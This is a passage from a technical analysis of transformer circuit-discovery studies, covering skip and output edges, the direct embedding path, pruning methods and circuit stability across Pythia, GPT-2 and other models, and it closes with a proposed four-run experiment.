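The share of layer pairs that are not adjacent is two-thirds for 6 layers and eleven-twelfths for 24. The exact base rate, meaning the share of all edges that skip at least one layer, also includes edges from the embedding and edges to the output. Pythia-70M has 6 layers with 9 components each. Ten pairs of layers are not adjacent, which gives $10\times 81=810$ skip edges between components. Another 45 run from the embedding to components after the first layer, 45 run to the output from components before the last layer, and one is the direct edge from embedding to output. The total is 901 of 1,324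 edges, or 68%.

| Model | Layers | Share of graph kept | Skip edges in circuit | Skip edges in graph | Edges into the output, in circuit | Edges into the output, in graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 30.9% | 62.2% | 68.1% | 12–13% | 4.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12.3% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 9% | 1.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 4.4% | 88.7% | 91.7% | 7–8% | 0.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 9.1% | 79.2% | 87.7% | 7–8% | 1.4% |
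| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2.8% | 84.4% | 91.7% | 7–8% | 0.5% |

In all five models, the circuits contain a smaller share of skip edges than a random selection would. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, ACDC kept about 2.6% of the skip edges and 5.3% of the others. (Bayat Makou and colleagues report a few edges within a single layer. These models have no edges between blocks in the same layer, so they may count the embedding as part of the first layer, which would lower the base rates by at most 1.5 percentage points.) The skip share rises from 62% to 89% between the 6-layer and the 24-layer models, as the formula predicts, so the rise isn't evidence that larger models rely more on long-range connections. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found a slight preference for long-range connections among edges between heads, so whether skip edges are over- or underrepresented may depend on the model or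 the selection method.

Edges into the output make up a far larger share of the circuits than of the full graph. In Pythia-70M, ACDC kept about 52 of the 55 output edges. In Pythia-1.4B, it kept about 40% of the output edges, compared with 2.8% of all edges. This is partly because every route except the direct path has to end in an output edge, so one output edge can carry the combined result of many routes.

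These shares don't show whether ACDC kept the direct edge, since it would be one edge among several hundred or several thousand. ACDC could have kept it even though the last word alone gives no clue to the target. ACDC here compares the model's whole output distribution before and after a cut, so it can keep an edge because it changes the probabilities of wrong words.

The importance of intermediate edges is easier to establish. Input edges make up at most 4.5% of the circuits and edges into the output at most 12.9%, so at least 82% of the edges kept are intermediate. Edge counts are weak evidence of importance, but a separate analysis with EAP-IG scores gives a lower bound for input and intermediate edges combined. Bayat Makou and colleagues split each edge's score by token position and found 64–74% of the total at the last position. The direct edge and the output edges can affect the prediction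 only from that position, so the other 26–36% must belong to input and intermediate edges. Some of the score at the last position also belongs to them.

The known mechanism for copying, in which a later head relies on the output of an earlier one, also needs intermediate edges. These heads appear in the circuits for nearly all frequency bands.

Circuit size depends heavily on the task, so the percentage of a model's edges that its circuits use means little unless the task is named. In Pythia-70M, the same procedure kept about 30 edges for subject–verb agreement and about 410 for copying. In Pythia-1.4B, it kept 386 and about 2,280, respectively.

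### Twenty edges in the animacy task

Punzo and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". An inspector is usually a person, while a flood usually has an inanimate cause. The score is the average logit of 401–450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns. It should be positive on the first prompt and negative on the second.

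They first looked for the smallest circuit that recovers 85% of the difference between the two prompts. In GPT-2 small, this circuit has 1,342 connections, about 12% of the 11,611 in their graph, which merges each head's three inputs into one. In Qwen3 4B, the circuit has only 1.74% of the connections.

Then they removed the highest-scoring connections from the full model, and found that removing just 20 was enough to destroy the behaviour:

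| Model | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Without the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The alternatives in the last column were nine consecutive groups of 20 from ranks 21–200 and 100 random sets from the same ranks, so none contained any of the top 20. The result shows that the top 20 include something essential, but not that all 20 are essential. If removing one connection caused most of the damage, removing any set that didn't include it would look harmless by comparison.

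The edge from the embedding to the first MLP block is a good candidate for such a connection. It is among the highest-scoring edges in the study, and the first MLP block is by a wide margin the most important component in GPT-2 small. The edge is also some of the best evidence that intermediate edges matter. The two prompts differ only in the verb, so the edge carries a different signal only at the verb's position. The MLP block's output there can affect the prediction only if a later head moves it to the last position, so at least one intermediate edge must carry that signal, however large the direct or output edges are.

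In the GPT-2 result, cutting 20 connections is enough to break the behaviour, but reproducing most of it takes 1,342. This would be expected if many routes share a few early links. Cutting a shared link would disable every route that uses it, but the signal also needs the later links to reach the output.

Both prompts end in "the", so the direct edge's score is exactly zero and it can't be among the top 20. For the same reason, the direct path's effect drops out of the faithfulness figures. The diagram of GPT-2's top 20 edges includes the logits, so at least one of those edges ends there, and it must be an output edge.

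But the direct path could have influenced which prompts entered the study, even though it scores zero in the circuit analysis. Punzo and colleagues kept a pair only if the full model's score was positive on the first prompt and negative on the second, which was true of 45–50% of pairs. Suppose the blocks alone would give scores of 1.6 and −0.4, and the embedding of "the" adds 0.6 to both through the direct path. The scores become 2.2 and 0.2, and the pair is excluded because the second score is no longer negative.

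### Training a model to have a smaller circuit

Senthil Kumar's method alternates between pruning and training. It ranks the remaining edges by EAP-IG, removes the lowest-ranked, and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, until the pruned model again matches the original model's predictions. It accepts the cut only if task accuracy and general language ability stay within set limits.

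Across four tasks and eight models, the resulting circuits had on average 8.1 times fewer edges than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, and they were smaller in 30 of the 32 task-model combinations. Pruning on the same schedule without training gave circuits 7.4 times larger than the trained ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights rather than from a better search. The reduction ranged from 18.2 times for repeated word pairs to 2.7 times for docstrings.

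The adapter changes only matrices inside the attention and MLP blocks, and leaves the embedding and unembedding fixed. Training therefore can't change the direct path's table of scores, only the scale that the final normalisation applies to it. It can still shift computation from one block to another, or change how much the blocks rely on what the direct path already supplies.

Senthil Kumar also reports how many of the retained edges run from a head to the logits. These counts leave out output edges from MLP blocks, so the full share of output edges could be higher.

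| | GPT-2 small: edges kept | Of these, head to logits | Qwen3-4B: edges kept | Of these, head to logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 58 | 17 (29%) | 135 | 34 (25%) |
| Agreement | 453 | 72 (16%) | 190 | 18 (9%) |
| Repeated word pairs | 160 | 50 (31%) | 88 | 33 (38%) |
| Docstrings | 144 | 34 (24%) | 608 | 121 (20%) |
| Whole graph | 2,041 | 144 (7%) | 43,993 | 1,152 (3%) |

As in the Pythia circuits, output edges are strongly over-represented. It also matters which head they come from. When Senthil Kumar replaced each head that fed the logits with another from the same layer, accuracy fell by a median of 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than guessing. But most of the edges in the table are input or intermediate edges, or come from MLP blocks.

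#### Concentration without the direct edge

These experiments also show that edge importance on IOI is concentrated in a small share of edges, not including the direct edge, which scores zero on these prompts. The participation ratio measures this concentration as an effective number of edges, which would be $N$ if $N$ edges had equal scores and all others had zero. For IOI, it was 50.7 out of 2,041 edges in the original GPT-2 small and 1,018 out of 43,993 in Qwen3-4B, or between 2% and 3% of the graph in each model.

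This shows that such findings don't always come from a large direct edge, but not how much higher the concentration would be if the direct edge could score.

#### A direct edge that may favour the wrong answer

In the agreement task, by contrast, Senthil Kumar's prompts put a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, and the corruption changes the number of both nouns. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" might become "The key to the cabinets". If the prompt ends in the second noun, the direct edge can have a nonzero score, but it probably favours the wrong verb.

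Suppose the embedding of "cabinet" lowers the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 0.4, and the embedding of "cabinets" raises it by 0.4. Removing the direct edge from the circuit replaces the first contribution with the second, so the logit difference rises by 0.8 towards the right answer, "are". Half of this increase comes from removing the harmful signal and half from the replacement, which happens to favour "are".

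This could help explain why agreement was the only task on which the circuits had a higher median accuracy than the original models (0.777 compared with 0.764). Senthil Kumar suggests that removing edges can cut off distracting signals. The direct path from the second noun would carry one such signal, though heads that read the same noun could have a similar effect.

The replacement can also push baseline accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. When every edge carried its corrupted signal, agreement accuracy was 15–38%, because the corrupted prompt calls for the opposite verb. On IOI, where the corrupted prompt favours neither answer, accuracy was close to 50%.

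### The replacement value can decide whether a circuit works

Senthil Kumar's circuits perform the tasks when the removed edges carry signals from a corrupted prompt, but some fail completely when those edges carry average signals instead. With average signals, a 512-edge docstring circuit in Llama-3.2-3B had 0% accuracy, while one of the same size in Llama-3.2-1B had 92%. Circuits of similar size from the unmodified models were also sensitive to the choice of replacement signals, so the training isn't the only cause.

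Bayat Makou and colleagues had the same problem. Their copying circuits worked when the removed edges carried signals from corrupted prompts, but in the three largest models accuracy fell to nearly zero when those edges carried zeros. Corrupted prompts preserve much of the model's normal activity, such as signals that indicate position or the general form of the text. A circuit that works with them may depend on this activity without including the edges that supply it.

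The direct path can be part of that hidden support. Replacing activations with ones from a corrupted prompt that has the same last token leaves the direct path intact, whereas replacing them with zeros or averages removes it unless the circuit includes the direct edge. The two tests differ in thousands of ways, so we can't assume this difference explains the failures. It is easy to check by restoring the embedding in the final sum and measuring accuracy again.

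### Does a task have one circuit?

If a behaviour has more than one circuit, an edge's absence from one of them is not good evidence that the edge is unimportant. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) challenges the assumption that circuits are unique, and Senthil Kumar cites it to support the claim that several faithful graphs may describe the same behaviour.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' repeated runs support this. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges found for a frequency band appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits performed almost equally well on one another's test data. The kinds of edge differ in how stable they are. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits from the same band, measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either:

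| Model | Edges into heads | Edges into MLP blocks | Edges into the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.74 |

The overlap for the output in Pythia-70M is high partly because the circuits keep nearly all 55 edges. Two random sets of 52 edges would have an overlap of about 0.90. In Pythia-1.4B, random sets of the observed size would have an overlap of only about 0.25, so the output edges there are more consistent than chance. The edges into heads and MLP blocks, which are mostly intermediate edges, vary much more from run to run.

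Intermediate edges may still matter as a group. If a signal can take either of two routes, ACDC may keep one in the first run and the other in the second. Counting only edges that appear in every run would then leave out both routes, although the model needs at least one of them. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five frequency conditions recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while edges found in at least three of the five recovered nearly all of it.

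By contrast, Punzo and colleagues found no effective backup for the animacy circuit. After they removed the whole circuit and searched the rest of the graph, the best circuit they found had a faithfulness below 0.001. Even when they removed only the top 20 connections, no new circuit exceeded 0.06.

The two results are compatible. Many circuits can differ in most of their edges and still share a few that they all need, such as the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block. Removing those edges would disable every alternative. Punzo and colleagues' test rules out a separate backup under their search method, but not another circuit that overlaps with the first at these edges, and they say that the circuits needn't be unique.

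Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in 19 circuits that were small enough, and for 11 of them no smaller subset still worked. Those 11 circuits are therefore minimal, but this exhaustive test also does not rule out a different circuit that uses edges outside them.

Senthil Kumar also removed edges in pairs and found at least one interacting pair in every circuit tested. In 87% of the strong interactions, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Edges in series would produce this pattern, and so would an accuracy score already at its minimum. Redundant routes make the joint effect larger than the sum, so adding up single-edge scores can overestimate or underestimate how much the intermediate edges matter together.

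### Pruning individual weights

Each edge in these graphs represents a whole matrix of connections. In a 2026 analysis of virtual weights, Anthropic researchers studied the individual entries. A virtual weight is the effective weight between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream, calculated by multiplying the output weights of one by the input weights of the other. By this definition, every entry in the direct path's table is a virtual weight between an input token and an output token.

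Pruning the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, while pruning 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. Pruning the additional 15% therefore increased the loss about nine times as much as pruning the first 70%. Importance is concentrated among individual weights too, but the remaining 15–30% is still far more weights than the 20 connections in the animacy study.

A large entry is not necessarily "effective" in the sense used here. In Turner, Wu and Batson's model, the "utions" entry is oversized but nearly harmless. Pruning by size would keep it and might remove smaller entries that matter more. Similarly, large numbers in a direct edge's table don't necessarily make that edge effective.

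The overall pruning figures can't show how important the direct path is. Pruning could worsen two models by the same 0.01 nats, mostly by removing entries in the direct path's table in one and weights between blocks in the other. Separating the two effects would require pruning the table alone, then everything else, at the same percentages.

### A model with a built-in bigram table

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models in which most weights are zero. These models have a separate dense bigram table that adds a row of scores for the current token straight to the logits. The table does the job of the direct path without using the embedding and unembedding.

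A table of this kind can do this better than an ordinary direct path because it has no rank limit. It can also store scores that would otherwise take up sparse weights, such as the weights in a first MLP block that helps predict bigrams.

The main result is that the sparse models' circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar loss. How much of this difference comes from sparse weights depends on how the bigram table was used. If only the sparse models have a table, their circuits may be smaller partly because it supplies the bigram predictions. If the table also stays on during pruning and its entries don't count as edges, each circuit gets those predictions without adding to its edge count.

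The table's direct benefit also depends on the task. It could give the sparse circuits little direct advantage on a balanced task such as IOI, although it might still have freed weights for other uses during training. A fair test would give the dense models the same table, match the losses again, and compare circuits with the table on and off. The change in loss from switching off the table would also show how much each model relies on it. But that figure wouldn't apply to an ordinary transformer, where the direct path has to share one residual stream with everything else.

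### The missing comparison

The three circuit studies make a good case that intermediate edges matter. These edges make up most of the Pythia copying circuits, and the animacy signal can't get from the first MLP block to the prediction without them. But they are less stable than output edges and harder to score one at a time. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence that an edge doesn't matter when it is a single intermediate edge than when it is the direct edge, whose role no other edge can take over.

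None of the studies tested whether a strong direct path makes intermediate edges look less important than they are. That would take prompts on which the direct path affects the answer, and a replacement that allows its edge to score. The intermediate edges also need to be cut as a group, since cutting them singly would miss redundant routes. Four runs are enough:

| Run | Direct edge | Intermediate edges | Example score |
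|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | 4.0 |
| 2 | on | cut | 2.5 |
| 3 | cut | on | 3.0 |
| 4 | cut | cut | 1.5 |

In this invented example, cutting the intermediate edges lowers the score by 1.5 whether the direct edge is on or off, so the direct path hides none of their effect. If run 4 scored 0.5 instead, cutting them would lower the score by 2.5 with the direct edge off but only 1.5 with it on, so the direct path would be hiding part of their effect.

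Cutting the direct edge should replace its signal with zeros or an average embedding from ordinary text, while cutting the intermediate edges can replace their signals with those from a corrupted prompt. Input and output edges stay on throughout, so each block still receives the current embedding and writes to the final sum. Reporting both logit differences and probabilities would help show whether an interaction comes only from saturation.
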